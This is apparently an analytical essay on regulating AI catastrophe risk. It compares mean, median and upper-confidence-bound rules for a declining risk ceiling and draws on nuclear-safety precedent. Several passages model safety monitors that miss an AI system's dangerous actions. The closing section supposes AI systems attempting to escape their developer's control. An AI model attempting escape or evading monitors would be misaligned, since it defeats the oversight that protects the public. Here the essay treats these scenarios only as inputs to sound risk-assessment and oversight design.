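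Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%, and about half of them were below 3%. A single low answer makes the product low, and high answers to the other steps can't compensate because no answer can exceed 100%.

The method comes from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has seen no sign of aliens. Bates explains it with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The mean number of civilisations is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

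The arithmetic mean is misleading in the aliens example, but not for a risk ceiling. The mean of 5 billion counts civilisations, when the question is whether any exist. The probability that any exist is 50%, which is itself a mean, half of 100% plus half of zero. In Bates's simulations the quantity being averaged is already a probability of catastrophe, so its arithmetic mean, around 15%, is the figure the regulator needs.

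Bates's own results show that 1.6% is too low as a probability. The risk is 50% or more in about 5% of the simulated worlds, and those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Random sampling does not lower the arithmetic mean, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. The fall from about 15% to 1.6% therefore comes entirely from reporting a different kind of average.

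Bates is more persuasive about what to do next. If half of the plausible worlds are fairly safe and a few are extremely dangerous, it is worth spending a lot to find out which kind we live in, and a regulator who looks only at the mean might miss this. The essay concedes that it is debatable whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, that the survey answers may not reflect reality, and that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the steps are correlated.

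Anyone who calculates a mean risk from the means of its parts has to account for correlation between the parts. Suppose engineers believe that a type of monitor misses 1% of dangerous actions by an AI system, but allow a one in ten chance that it misses 50%. The mean miss rate is 5.9%. If a company installs two such monitors, multiplying their means gives a 0.35% chance that both miss a dangerous action. But the monitors are of the same type, so if one misses 50%, the other does too. The correct mean is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, which is about seven times as high. This is true even if the monitors miss independently of each other at any given miss rate.

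Nuclear engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) says analysts must account for it in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates a plant's risk from its parts. An assessor who puts the mean of every input into a model can therefore get an answer well below the mean risk.

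### A median for Yucca Mountain

US regulators once proposed to judge compliance on a median. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets radiation limits for Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site Congress selected for possibly storing spent nuclear fuel, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies them when it decides on a licence. The law required the EPA's standards to be consistent with the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down part of the first standards because they required compliance for only 10,000 years, a period the court ruled was inconsistent with those findings.

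In 2005 the EPA proposed dose limits that would cover a million years. For the first 10,000 years, the mean of the projected doses would have to stay within 0.15 millisieverts a year. After that, the limit would rise 23-fold to 3.5 millisieverts a year, and the NRC would compare it with the median instead of the mean. A few very high projections can raise a mean a great deal but barely affect a median, and over a million years some projections may well be extreme.

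NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, objected that half of all doses would be above the limit and that large numbers of people would receive far more. The first claim is nearly right, but the projections are alternative calculations of the dose to one hypothetical person with high exposure, not the doses of different people. If the median were exactly at the limit, there would be an even chance that this person's dose would exceed it. That is hardly more reassuring, since people who live near the site would tend to be exposed to the same leak.

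The EPA's final rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), lowered the limit after 10,000 years to 1 millisievert a year. It also dropped the median and used the arithmetic mean for the whole million years. If the chance of cancer is proportional to the dose, as radiation regulators usually assume, the mean was the better choice because the mean dose, unlike the median, determines the expected number of cancers.

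### Choosing and pressing the assessors

The strongest practical objection to the mean is that it depends heavily on the most alarmed assessor. In the example of five assessors, her answer of 1 in 100 makes up 90% of the total. If the other four had all answered zero, the mean would still be 2 in 1,000 and the developers would still fail. If she resigned, the mean would be 2.8 in 10,000 and they would pass.

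As the ceiling falls, an assessor can be less alarmed and still fail the developers single-handedly. With five equally weighted assessors, one answer above five times the ceiling is enough, whatever the others think. In the running example, that means an answer above 1 in 2,560 in year 8, and above about 1 in 328,000 in year 15. Long before year 15, averaging the answers is almost the same as failing the developers whenever any assessor is seriously worried.

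Whether this is a fault depends on how likely the worried assessor is to be right. If she has a one in five chance of being right, the probability of catastrophe is above 2 in 1,000, and the rule is working properly. If the regulator gives her less than about 7% of the total weight and divides the rest equally among the others, the developers pass at a ceiling of 1 in 1,000. The verdict can therefore depend on a weight that nobody knows how to measure.

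The AI Futures Project proposes a weighted average that would use the same weights for every company. This would stop a government from favouring one developer by changing the weights for it, but officials could still choose weights that lower every company's estimate, or appoint assessors whose views they already know.

A median also depends on appointments, sometimes more than a mean does, because whoever appoints the majority of assessors decides the result. If the government replaced the two assessors with the lowest estimates with two who say 1 in 100, the median would rise a hundredfold, to 1 in 100, while the mean would rise less than threefold, to 6.2 in 1,000.

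Under a mean rule with a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, a company can pass by persuading the assessor with the highest estimate to lower it from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 260. At a stricter ceiling of 1 in 20,000, a median rule is easier to pass by lobbying, because the company only has to persuade the middle assessor to halve her estimate. Under a mean rule, it would have to bring the two highest estimates down to around 1 in 14,000 each, cutting one by a factor of more than 140 and the other by a factor of 14. A declining schedule eventually reaches strict ceilings, so the mean offers better protection against pressure to lower the estimates.

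Judging compliance on the mean of assessors' risk estimates offers worse protection against someone who wants the estimates higher. The AI Futures Project also worries that a malicious government could use risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, whereas a limit on computing power would apply to all frontier companies equally. Such a government would need only one cooperative assessor to raise the mean.

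A regulator could take away that power by dropping the highest and lowest answers before averaging. In the example of five, this lowers the mean to 3.7 in 10,000, a sixth of the original, and the developers pass. But it also gives no weight to the assessor who thinks the danger is greatest, and if she might be right, the guarantee about total risk no longer holds. A better protection is probably to make assessors publish their reasoning, so that an extreme answer in either direction has to survive criticism. This wouldn't prove that anyone's judgment was biased, but it would show how the assessors reached their answers.

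### How the nuclear commission uses means

The NRC's treatment of operating reactors is the best-established precedent for judging risk on a mean. Its guidelines are frequencies of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for large, early releases of radioactivity. Both come from the commission's 1986 safety goals, which say that reactors should add at most 0.1% to the other risks the public faces.

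Callan (1997), then the NRC's executive director for operations, set out the choice of statistic for the commissioners in *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation*. His staff considered comparing the guideline with the mean, a percentile, or both the mean and the 95th percentile, with a higher limit for the percentile. They found no clear theoretical advantage in any option. The mean and the high percentiles both depend on the tails of the distribution, and the shape of those tails is partly arbitrary.

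The staff recommended the mean chiefly because the commission had intended its safety goals to be compared with means. They also regarded the mean as consistent with classical decision theory, but this mattered less to them, so the precedent gives only modest support to the argument from probability. It does show that a limit should be used with the statistic it was set for, since a regulator who compares medians with a limit meant for means in effect loosens the limit.

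According to Callan, the mean in typical reactor studies falls at roughly the 70th to 80th percentile. If the distributions are lognormal, this corresponds to error factors of about 6 to 16 and a mean 1.7 to 4 times the median. Choosing the mean over the median therefore changes the result by a factor of four at most for a typical reactor study, compared with a factor of 22 for the five assessors. With still wider uncertainty, the mean can even be above the 95th percentile. The NRC settled on means in a field where the choice between mean and median matters much less than it would for AI.

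The NRC does not rely on the mean alone either. Callan's staff wanted analysts to identify the assumptions that matter most, list reasonable alternatives, and recalculate the risk under each. This keeps the evidence separate from an analyst's judgment about which assumption is best. Drouin and colleagues suggest a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action to address accident pathways missing from the analysis. If the comparison with the guideline is unfavourable, an operator can refine the analysis, change the proposal, or add compensating safety measures. The operator must justify the methods and data throughout.

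A plant that exceeds the guideline doesn't have to close, but its operator is restricted in the changes it may make. Under the draft rules, the operator of a plant above 1 in 10,000 could propose only changes that reduced the risk or left it the same. Callan considered this impractical because nobody could rule out that an apparently neutral change slightly increased the risk. He recommended allowing increases of less than one in a million per reactor-year, as long as the staff tracked how they added up. If a plant seemed to be above the guideline, the operator would also have to explain why it couldn't make the change in a way that reduced risk.

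Callan chose one in a million partly because it is about the smallest difference that reactor models can resolve. Minor technical choices, such as how unlikely an accident sequence must be before the analyst leaves it out, can easily shift the result by more than that. Even if models of AI catastrophe became as good as those for reactors, from year 15 onwards a modeller's small choices could move the mean across the running example's ceiling.

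In the industry's comments on the draft, some companies warned that a guideline covering all causes of core damage would discourage operators from calculating the risk from, for example, periods when the reactor is shut down. Each pathway added to a model raises the total estimated risk, so an operator near the limit has a reason to leave pathways out. An AI developer whose compliance was judged on its own model would have the same incentive, which is an argument for having someone else do the modelling.

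*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of more than twenty regulators and technical organisations, and shows that practice varies between countries. A core-damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year is a common benchmark, especially for new plants. The United States and Japan use 1 in 10,000 as an objective, while Hungary and Switzerland use it as a limit for existing plants. The Dutch limit is 1 in 1,000,000. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria. The survey doesn't record whether each country compares its figure with a mean or a median. If one country used the mean and another the median, the same figure could differ in strictness by a factor of up to four, given uncertainties like those Callan describes.

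Callan's staff accepted mean estimates because the calculated risk was only one of several considerations, alongside safety margins and independent layers of protection. They noted that regulators would need greater confidence in the calculation if it played a more dominant role. The American approach is therefore a weaker model for a numerical ceiling on AI risk, under which a developer's permission to continue would depend on the estimate alone.

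## Judging compliance on an upper confidence bound

A regulator can compare the ceiling with the top of an assessor's range instead of her best estimate. An *upper confidence bound* is a value that she believes, with a stated level of confidence such as 95%, the true risk does not exceed. Under an upper-bound rule, developers comply only if this bound is no higher than the ceiling, which in effect makes verification the condition for compliance.

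### What the 95% refers to

A frequentist bound comes from a procedure that, if used repeatedly, would give a bound below the true risk at most 5% of the time. A Bayesian bound is the 95th percentile of the assessor's probability distribution for the risk. The choice can change the verdict, as it would for core damage in American reactors if the limit were 10 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The frequentist bound is about 12 in 10,000, which would fail, and the Bayesian bound is 7.8 in 10,000, which would pass.

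The two bounds also limit different mistakes. With a frequentist bound, at most 5% of the systems that exceed the ceiling will pass, whereas with a Bayesian bound, at most 5% of the systems that pass will exceed the ceiling. The Bayesian limit holds only if the assessor is well calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time. If 1,000 dangerous systems and 10 safe ones were assessed, a frequentist rule might let through 50 dangerous systems and at most 10 safe ones.

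Calculating risk by simulation can introduce another 95% figure. The assessor draws the uncertain inputs at random, runs the model and repeats this n times. The chance that every result falls below the model's true 95th percentile is 0.95^n, which drops below 5% at n = 59, so she can be 95% confident that the highest of 59 results is above that percentile. Engineers call such a value a 95/95 bound. The 95th percentile reflects uncertainty about the inputs, while the 95% confidence level reflects only sampling error. A million runs would nearly eliminate the sampling error but leave the uncertainty about the inputs unchanged, and neither figure accounts for the possibility that the model is wrong. An assessor may therefore be able to meet a rule requiring 95% confidence in a simulated mean just by running the model more times.

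We can't get a useful frequentist bound on the annual risk of an AI catastrophe, because verifying even a 1% ceiling would take 300 years without a catastrophe. An upper-bound rule for AI would have to use a Bayesian bound, so its protection depends on how well calibrated the assessors are.

### Clearing dangerous systems and stopping safe ones

The difference from a point-estimate rule is easiest to see where testing is possible. Suppose a safety monitor must miss fewer than 1% of dangerous actions, and an assessor tests it on 300 of them. Under the upper-bound rule, the monitor passes only if it misses none, since a single miss would put the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at about 1.6%. A point-estimate rule would allow up to two misses, because two in 300 is 0.67% and three is exactly 1%.

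| True miss rate | Chance of passing, upper bound | Chance of passing, point estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 6% |
| 1% | 5% | 42% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.6% |

A monitor exactly at the limit passes 42% of the time when judged on the point estimate and 5% of the time when judged on the upper bound. But a monitor twice as good as required also fails on the upper bound nearly 80% of the time.

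More testing makes a safe monitor less likely to fail. With 3,000 trials, a monitor can miss up to 20 actions and still pass on the upper bound, and one with a true miss rate of 0.5% passes about 92% of the time. If the regulator uses the point estimate instead, a monitor exactly at the limit still passes nearly half the time, even with more trials. Using the upper bound thus lets the regulator fix the chance that a system at the limit passes, and leaves the developer to reduce the chance that a safe system fails by gathering more evidence.

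### A worked example with lognormal uncertainty

Suppose an assessor's median estimate of the annual risk is 1 in 10,000 and her error factor is 10, so her 95th percentile is 1 in 1,000. If her uncertainty is lognormal, her mean is 2.7 in 10,000. If her beliefs stay the same from year to year, the developers in the running example would first fail in year 8 if judged on the median, in year 7 on the mean and in year 5 on the 95th percentile.

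With the same error factor, the developers would need a median of at most 1 in 100,000 for the 95% bound to meet a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. The table gives the highest median that passes at other error factors.

| Error factor | Passes on the mean | Passes on the 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 85,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1 million |

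With an error factor of 10, the two rules give different results when the median risk estimate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 27,000. In that range, the assessor believes there is a 76% to 95% chance that the true risk is below the ceiling, but the developers must still stop under the upper-bound rule.

The gap between the rules is smaller than one might expect. If z is the 95% point of the bell curve, 1.645, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the risk, then

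95th percentile / mean = e^(zσ − σ²/2)

This ratio peaks at 3.9 when σ equals z, which corresponds to an error factor of 15. So for lognormal uncertainty, the 95% bound is never more than about four times the mean. In the running example, where the ceiling halves every year, using the bound instead of the mean makes failure come at most two years earlier.

### Why uncertainty might count against the developer

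The first argument for the rule is that the burden of proof should fall on the developer, who builds the system, holds most of the evidence about it and profits from it, while other people bear much of the risk. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a University of California, Berkeley report, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue for "affirmative safety". Developers would have to demonstrate that a model is safe before releasing it, in a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of leaving others to discover failures afterwards. They add that governments would need enough expertise of their own to check these claims.

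They apply the same principle to particular uses of AI. In areas such as healthcare and lending, they would let regulators forbid a model because the risk estimates are too uncertain, even if the estimated risk is not yet critical.

Supporters also argue that developers should not benefit from knowing less about their systems. If a developer's ignorance raises the error factor from 10 to 100, the median may stay the same, but the 95% bound rises tenfold. This is a good argument against using the median but not against using the mean, which rises nineteenfold.

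Compared with using the mean, judging compliance on the upper bound also strengthens the incentive to produce better evidence only when uncertainty is already moderate. If research lowers the error factor from 10 to 3 without changing the median, the bound falls by a factor of 3.3 and the mean by a factor of 2.1. If it lowers the error factor from 30 to 10, the bound falls by a factor of 3 and the mean by a factor of 3.2.

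With an upper bound, a regulator can tell the public with 95% confidence that the limit is being met, which the mean alone doesn't allow. People who disagree about extremes can also agree more easily on the bound than on the mean. If two assessors both give a 3% chance that the risk is high, but one thinks a high risk would be 5% and the other 50%, their means differ tenfold, but their 95% bounds may be identical.

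With few assessors, however, the bound gives each of them a veto. The 95th percentile of five equally weighted answers is the highest answer, so any assessor whose answer exceeds the ceiling can fail the developers alone. With 21 assessors, each has less than 5% of the weight, so a single alarmed assessor no longer affects the result. A regulator could therefore remove the veto just by enlarging the panel.

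### What exists for AI so far

Raman and colleagues suggest something close to this rule for uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. Developers would check that either the mean uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval is below a threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend a larger sample to narrow the interval. They don't choose between the two tests, and neither test concerns the annual probability of a catastrophe.

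In the randomised laboratory trial described earlier, novices with language models did slightly worse than those without (5.2% against 6.6%), so the model would pass at any threshold above zero if judged on the mean. Whether it passes on the upper bound depends on the number of participants. With the same percentages, the 95% upper bound would be roughly 4 percentage points for groups of 100 and roughly 1 for groups of 400.

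Enlarging the sample is sound advice if the assessor plans for it. If a developer may instead discard a failed test and start again, the 5% limit on mistakes no longer holds. A monitor exactly at the 1% limit would have a 14% chance of passing at least one of three separate 300-trial tests, and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The assessor can fix the number of tests in advance or use statistical bounds that stay valid however often she looks at the results. She can't enlarge the sample for the annual risk of catastrophe, because there is no more data to collect.

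Raman and colleagues also want the threshold itself to include a safety margin, particularly for models whose weights the developer will publish, because nobody can recall such a model. One of their examples is a limit halfway to the ability of a human expert. They recommend judging models against some thresholds as if they had no safeguards, because users can often bypass safeguards or remove them with further training. But they don't want a limit so low that any detectable effect breaches it. A large study can find an uplift that is statistically significant but too small to matter, and developers would have less reason to run sensitive tests if every such finding counted against them. The upper-bound rule avoids this problem as long as the threshold is well above zero, because a larger study then makes it easier for a harmless model to pass.

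A fixed margin for uncertainty is the same size for a well-understood system as for a poorly understood one, whereas the gap between an estimate and its upper confidence bound grows with the uncertainty. To set a sensible margin, a regulator has to guess in advance how uncertain the estimates will be.

Company policies do not include the numbers that an upper-bound rule requires. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as of March 2025. None of the frameworks stated how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions, and none set out a process for estimating probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI, published the essay, but the views in it are those of its authors,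 not of MIRI as a whole.

Collman and colleagues mainly object that companies list the dangers they can identify but do not estimate the total risk. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because researchers did not yet understand it well enough. They would have accepted as a valid reason an argument that the risk from such persuasion was below some stated percentage. They contrast this with the oil industry, where managers must either sign off a documented risk or plan how to reduce it. After accidents and near misses, investigators in that industry try to identify and document risks that were previously unknown.

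They also point out that tests of a model's abilities show the least it can do, because users may later draw out more. An assessor who bases a risk estimate on such tests therefore lacks the evidence about the upper end of the range that an upper-bound rule requires.

Three of the questions they want companies to answer would help to estimate that upper end: how likely is the company to fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, to fail to detect it, or to be unable to protect against it? Suppose an assessor puts each chance at 2% and treats the three failures as independent. The chance of at least one failure is then 5.9%. Because this is above 5%, her 95% bound has to reflect the risk in cases where the company's process has failed, which is much harder to estimate than the risk when everything works.

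Collman and colleagues expect that an honest estimate would show the risk to be unacceptable, so companies may well see their demand as a way to stop development. They answer the worry that critics would attack any published number by saying that the purpose is to invite such criticism. A guess can still help people find where they disagree, but it is much weaker support for claiming with 95% confidence that the risk is below a ceiling.

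### A formal version

*CENTRY*, the framework that divides a risk budget among datasets, hardware and models, contains a mathematical version of the upper-bound rule. Its "risk" is expected harm over a period, but the same inequality works for an annual risk r and a ceiling c. The estimated probability that r exceeds c must satisfy

P̂(r > c) ≤ δ − ε

where δ is the permitted chance of exceeding the ceiling and ε is a calibration error, the most by which the estimate may understate the true chance. With δ at 5% and ε at zero, this is exactly the rule that the Bayesian 95% bound must not exceed the ceiling. If assessors might understate the chance by 2 percentage points, they have to be 97% confident instead. If they might understate it by more than 5 points, nobody can pass.

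The framework also covers several limits at once. If the permitted chances of exceeding each component's limit in each period add up to 5%, then the chance of exceeding any limit in any period is at most 5%. Splitting that 5% equally among three components over twelve months leaves a permitted chance of 1 in 720 for each component each month, and the calibration error must be even smaller.

Applied to a declining schedule, the same reasoning shows that a 95% level every year is too weak if the regulator wants 95% confidence that developers meet all the ceilings. The permitted chances have to decline as well, so that their sum stays finite. If they halve every year and total 5%, the assessor must be 97.5% confident in the first year and 99.98% confident in year 8. With an error factor of 10, the ceiling in year 8 would then require a median of about 1 in 1.8 million, not 1 in 128,000. (This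 is cautious, because the same mistake may lie behind the doubt in every year, in which case the yearly chances overlap.)

ε is hard to find. *CENTRY* infers risk ratings from how an AI system interacts with its surroundings, and regulates the system according to those ratings. One of its theorems states that the chance of the true risk exceeding its budget is at most α + η, where α is the chance that the rating is above its limit and η is the chance that the true risk is over budget while the rating is within its limit. An assessor can measure how often a rating crosses its limit, but can't measure η without some other way of knowing the true risk. The paper acknowledges that its calibration assumptions do not hold automatically in real deployments and need empirical support.

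A company could collect that support for failures that happen often enough to count, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. By the rule of three, even showing that fewer than 1 in 720 approved systems exceed the limit would take about 2,200 approved systems, all with true risks known to be within the limit. The framework therefore makes the rule precise but doesn't solve the shortage of evidence.

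### When the bound passes and the mean fails

An upper bound sounds more cautious than a mean, but it isn't always. Suppose a developer presents an argument that the annual risk is one in a million. The assessor thinks there is a 4% chance that the argument is wrong, and that the risk would then be 50%. Her 95th percentile is one in a million, because she is 96% sure of the argument. Her mean is

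0.96 × 0.000001 + 0.04 × 0.5 ≈ 0.02

or 2%. The system passes the running example's first ceiling of 1% with a margin of 10,000 on the upper bound, and fails it by a factor of two on the mean.

A higher confidence level would catch this case, since the 97% bound is 50%. But at 99% confidence, a 0.9% chance of the same flaw would still go unnoticed, and it would contribute 0.45% to the annual risk. In general, if α is the share of the assessor's probability that the bound leaves out, the mean can be as high as about c + α. For the bound to guarantee that the mean is no more than twice a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, she would need 99.99% confidence.

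The rule also gives the developer a reason not to look for the flaw. Suppose a review would certainly raise an alarm if the argument were wrong, and would raise a false alarm 25% of the time if it were right. The chance of an alarm would be 28%, and after an alarm the chance of a flaw would be 14% and the 95% bound would rise to 50%. A developer who already passes would gain nothing from this review and would have a 28% chance of failing because of it. If compliance were judged on the mean instead, the same developer would already be failing, and the review would be its best hope of passing.

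Upper bounds for individual companies also can't be added to get a bound on their total risk. If three developers each have an independent 4% chance of such a flaw, each passes alone. But the chance that at least one of their arguments is flawed is 11.5%, so the 95% bound on their combined risk is at least 50%. Since a risk ceiling covers all developers, an assessor must calculate the bound for their total risk and can't approve them one by one.

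The problem can also arise without a sudden flaw. With lognormal uncertainty, the ratio above falls below 1 when σ exceeds 2z, or 3.29, which corresponds to an error factor of about 224. Beyond that point, a few very high possible values raise the mean above the 95th percentile. A lognormal distribution allows values above 1, which a probability can't have. Correcting for this moves the crossover to an error factor of about 250 at a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, and into the thousands at a ceiling of 1%. With an error factor of 1,000 and a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, the developers need a median of 1 in 10 million to pass if judged on the bound, and about 1 in 39 million if judged on the mean.

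Righetti's estimates for a single biological pathway have error factors of 9 and 13, well below the crossover. An estimate of all AI risk might have a larger error factor, given the 170-fold gap between concerned and sceptical forecasters. But the possible flaw in the argument seems more serious, because someone can think an argument has a 4% chance of being wrong without assuming an extreme distribution.

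A regulator could deal with both cases by requiring both the mean and the 95% bound to be below the ceiling. A simpler rule would require the mean to be below a quarter of the ceiling. For lognormal uncertainty, this is at least as strict as the upper-bound rule, because the bound is never more than 3.9 times the mean. The system with the 4% flaw would still fail. The rule would also fit the US nuclear commission's preference for means. However, unlike the upper bound, it wouldn't directly show how confident the assessor is that developers are meeting the ceiling.

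### Is 95% arbitrary?

Probability theory gives no reason to prefer 95% over other confidence levels. With an error factor of 10 and a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, the developers need a median risk estimate no higher than 1 in 60,000 at 90% confidence, 1 in 100,000 at 95% and 1 in 260,000 at 99%. In the running example, the difference between 90% and 99% corresponds to about two years.

One can derive the confidence level from how bad a wrong approval is relative to a wrong refusal. If all wrong approvals are equally bad, and all wrong refusals are equally bad, then a 95% rule is right for someone who thinks a wrong approval is 19 times worse than a wrong refusal. Few people would choose a ratio as low as 19 when a wrong approval could lead to human extinction. But a higher ratio would still rest on the assumption that exceeding the ceiling slightly is as bad as exceeding it a thousandfold. The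 mean accounts for the size of the excess, which is a better reason to prefer it than the arbitrariness of any particular percentage.

### Intervals that are too narrow

The rule also rewards a developer whose assessor overstates her certainty. Suppose the ceiling is 1 in 10,000, her median estimate is 3 in 100,000, and an error factor of 30 would reflect her actual uncertainty. The 95% bound is then nine times the ceiling. If she reports an error factor of 3 instead, the bound falls below the ceiling and the system passes. Using the mean would be open to the same abuse, since it would fall from 2.5 to 0.4 in 10,000.

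An honest assessor can still report an interval that is too narrow. In their guidance for nuclear regulators, Drouin and colleagues treat three kinds of uncertainty in separate stages of the analysis: parameter uncertainty, which concerns the numbers in a risk model; model uncertainty; and completeness uncertainty, which concerns what the model leaves out. An assessor whose 95% bound covers only parameter uncertainty has assumed that the model is right and complete.

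Regulators can check assessors' calibration on questions with known answers. Over 60 such questions, a well-calibrated assessor's 95% bounds should be too low about three times. If they are too low nine times, the regulator has good reason to widen that assessor's intervals. This catches general overconfidence, but good calibration on frequent, ordinary events may not carry over to catastrophes. A regulator can also require assessors to state the probability that their argument is wrong, and the risk if it is. The possible error then affects the 95% bound if its probability is above 5%, and the mean whatever its probability.

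### When no system can pass

Once the ceiling falls below the smallest verifiable risk, even a perfectly safe system fails the upper-bound rule. The assessment no longer distinguishes safe developers from dangerous ones, so developers gain nothing under the rule by making their systems safer unless they can also produce a new kind of evidence.

Supporters can reply that the burden of proof is meant to work this way. This reply is more convincing when developers can get better evidence than when it would take thousands of years to show that even a perfectly safe system complies. Whether such a de facto ban counts as enforcing the ceiling is a separate question.

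Switching to the mean does not avoid the ban and may bring it forward. Suppose the best available estimate of the annual risk is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument behind it is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The mean is then about 1 in 10,000, and developers fail from year 8. They pass until year 14 on either the 95% bound or the median, because neither reflects the possible flaw.

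## Whether a ceiling too small to verify can be enforced

Suppose the running example has reached year 8. The ceiling is 1 in 12,800, and the best evidence can verify nothing below 1 in 1,000. A critic could argue that the rule no longer has any force:

1. To enforce a ceiling, a regulator must be able to tell developers who comply from developers who don't.
2. When the ceiling is below the smallest verifiable risk, no evidence can tell them apart.
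3. So the regulator can't enforce the ceiling.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises need qualifying. Whether a regulator needs to tell the two groups apart depends on what "enforce" means and on who has to prove what. The claim that no evidence can tell them apart is too strong, because an assessor who can't show that a system is within the ceiling may still be able to show that it is far above it.

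### Detecting, proving, penalising, deterring

A regulator detects a breach by finding good reason to believe that the true risk is above the ceiling, and proves it by convincing a court. It penalises a breach by imposing a fine or withdrawing a licence, and deters one by giving developers enough reason not to commit it.

The standard of proof depends on the court. In most civil cases in the US and the UK, a claim has to be more likely true than not. A claim that the risk exceeds the ceiling meets this standard if the median estimate of the risk is above the ceiling. Criminal courts require much stronger proof, and one might represent their standard as 95% confidence or higher.

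The assessor in the earlier example has a median of 1 in 10,000 and an error factor of 10. If her beliefs stay the same, she can certify compliance with 95% confidence through year 4 of the running example. From year 8, she considers a breach more likely than not. From year 11, when the ceiling drops below 1 in 100,000, she is 95% confident of a breach. Between years 5 and 10, neither the developer nor the regulator can prove its case at the 95% level, so whoever has the burden of proof loses.

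In this example, lowering the ceiling makes a breach easier to prove, the opposite of what the critic expects. But the proof depends on the low end of the assessor's range. If she thought there was a 6% chance that the risk was practically zero, she could never be 95% confident of a breach, however low the ceiling went.

A regulator has to impose penalties before the harm occurs, because after a catastrophe that kills most people or ends human control, there may be no court to issue a fine and no company to pay it. The regulator can therefore punish only estimates, documents or conduct that exist before the harm.

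Deterrence doesn't require proof in every case, or even in most. Let p be the chance that a developer in breach is fined, q the chance that a compliant developer is fined by mistake, and F the fine. A developer that cares only about money will comply if

(p − q) × F > cost of complying

Suppose an audit leads to fines for 30% of developers in breach and 10% of compliant ones, and that complying costs $1 billion. Any fine above $5 billion would then be enough to deter a breach. If the evidence couldn't distinguish the two groups at all, both would be fined at the same rate, and no fine would be large enough.

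So weak evidence can deter breaches, but it also exposes compliant developers to wrongful fines, in this case an expected $500 million each. The courts might also object to fining so many innocent developers. They would make up a quarter of those fined if half of all developers were in breach, and three quarters if only a tenth were.

### When the developer has to prove compliance

A legislature can avoid these difficulties by changing what counts as a breach. The law could forbid developers to operate unless an assessor certifies, with 95% confidence, that the annual risk is below the ceiling. The offence would then be operating without a certificate, which an inspector can detect in an afternoon and a prosecutor can prove without establishing the true risk. To enforce this rule, the regulator only has to know which developers are certified, not which are safe.

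If assessors cannot verify risks below 1 in 1,000, they issue their last certificates in year 4 of the running example. The rule is still enforceable in all four senses, but enforcing it means that everyone has to stop from year 5, including a developer whose systems are perfectly safe.

Stuart Russell, who puts the burden of proof on developers, would presumably welcome this rule. People who already want a pause might also like it because it gives developers several years' notice and a condition for starting again. AI companies would say the declining ceiling amounts to a ban.

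The companies could fairly complain that legislators who voted for a total risk of 2% decided how much danger to accept but not when development would stop. The same law could stop everyone in year 2 or in year 8, depending on what assessors can verify by then. The law should say either that AI development halts when nobody can qualify or what happens instead.

The simplest of the AI Futures Project's four options is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The project regards this as a stopgap until the government has rules that allow training to resume. Nobody has to estimate a risk to check whether a company is observing the pause.

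A halt might not bring the risk below the ceiling either. Released models would stay in use, and developers in other countries would continue. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. The ceiling covers all developers, so an assessor certifying the year after an American halt still couldn't verify the risk, even if the regulator had enforced the rule perfectly on every company within its reach.

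### Breaches that show up early

Outcomes alone provide very little evidence, even of gross breaches. If the annual ceiling is 1 in 10,000 and the true risk is 100 times as high, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or slightly less than 10%. The table gives the same calculation for other breaches of that ceiling.

| True annual risk | Multiple of the ceiling | Chance of a catastrophe within ten years | Years until a catastrophe is as likely as not |
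|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 6,931 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 693 |
| 1% | 100 | 9.6% | 69 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 65% | 7 |

If a regulator initially thinks developers are equally likely to be exactly at the ceiling or 100 times above it, ten years without a catastrophe should raise her confidence that they comply from 50% to only 52.5%. A catastrophe within those ten years would make her 99% sure that they had breached the ceiling, but too late to prevent the harm.

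Evidence gathered before a catastrophe can be far more informative. Suppose that every catastrophe would begin with an AI system trying to escape its developer's control, and that one attempt in 1,000 would get past all the safeguards and cause a catastrophe. An annual risk of 1% then implies about ten attempts a year, while a risk at the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 implies about one every ten years. If attempts are independent and the developer's logs record them, the chance of seeing three or more in a year is 99.7% at the 1% risk and less than 0.02% at the ceiling. One year of logs would therefore almost certainly be enough to detect a risk 100 times the ceiling.

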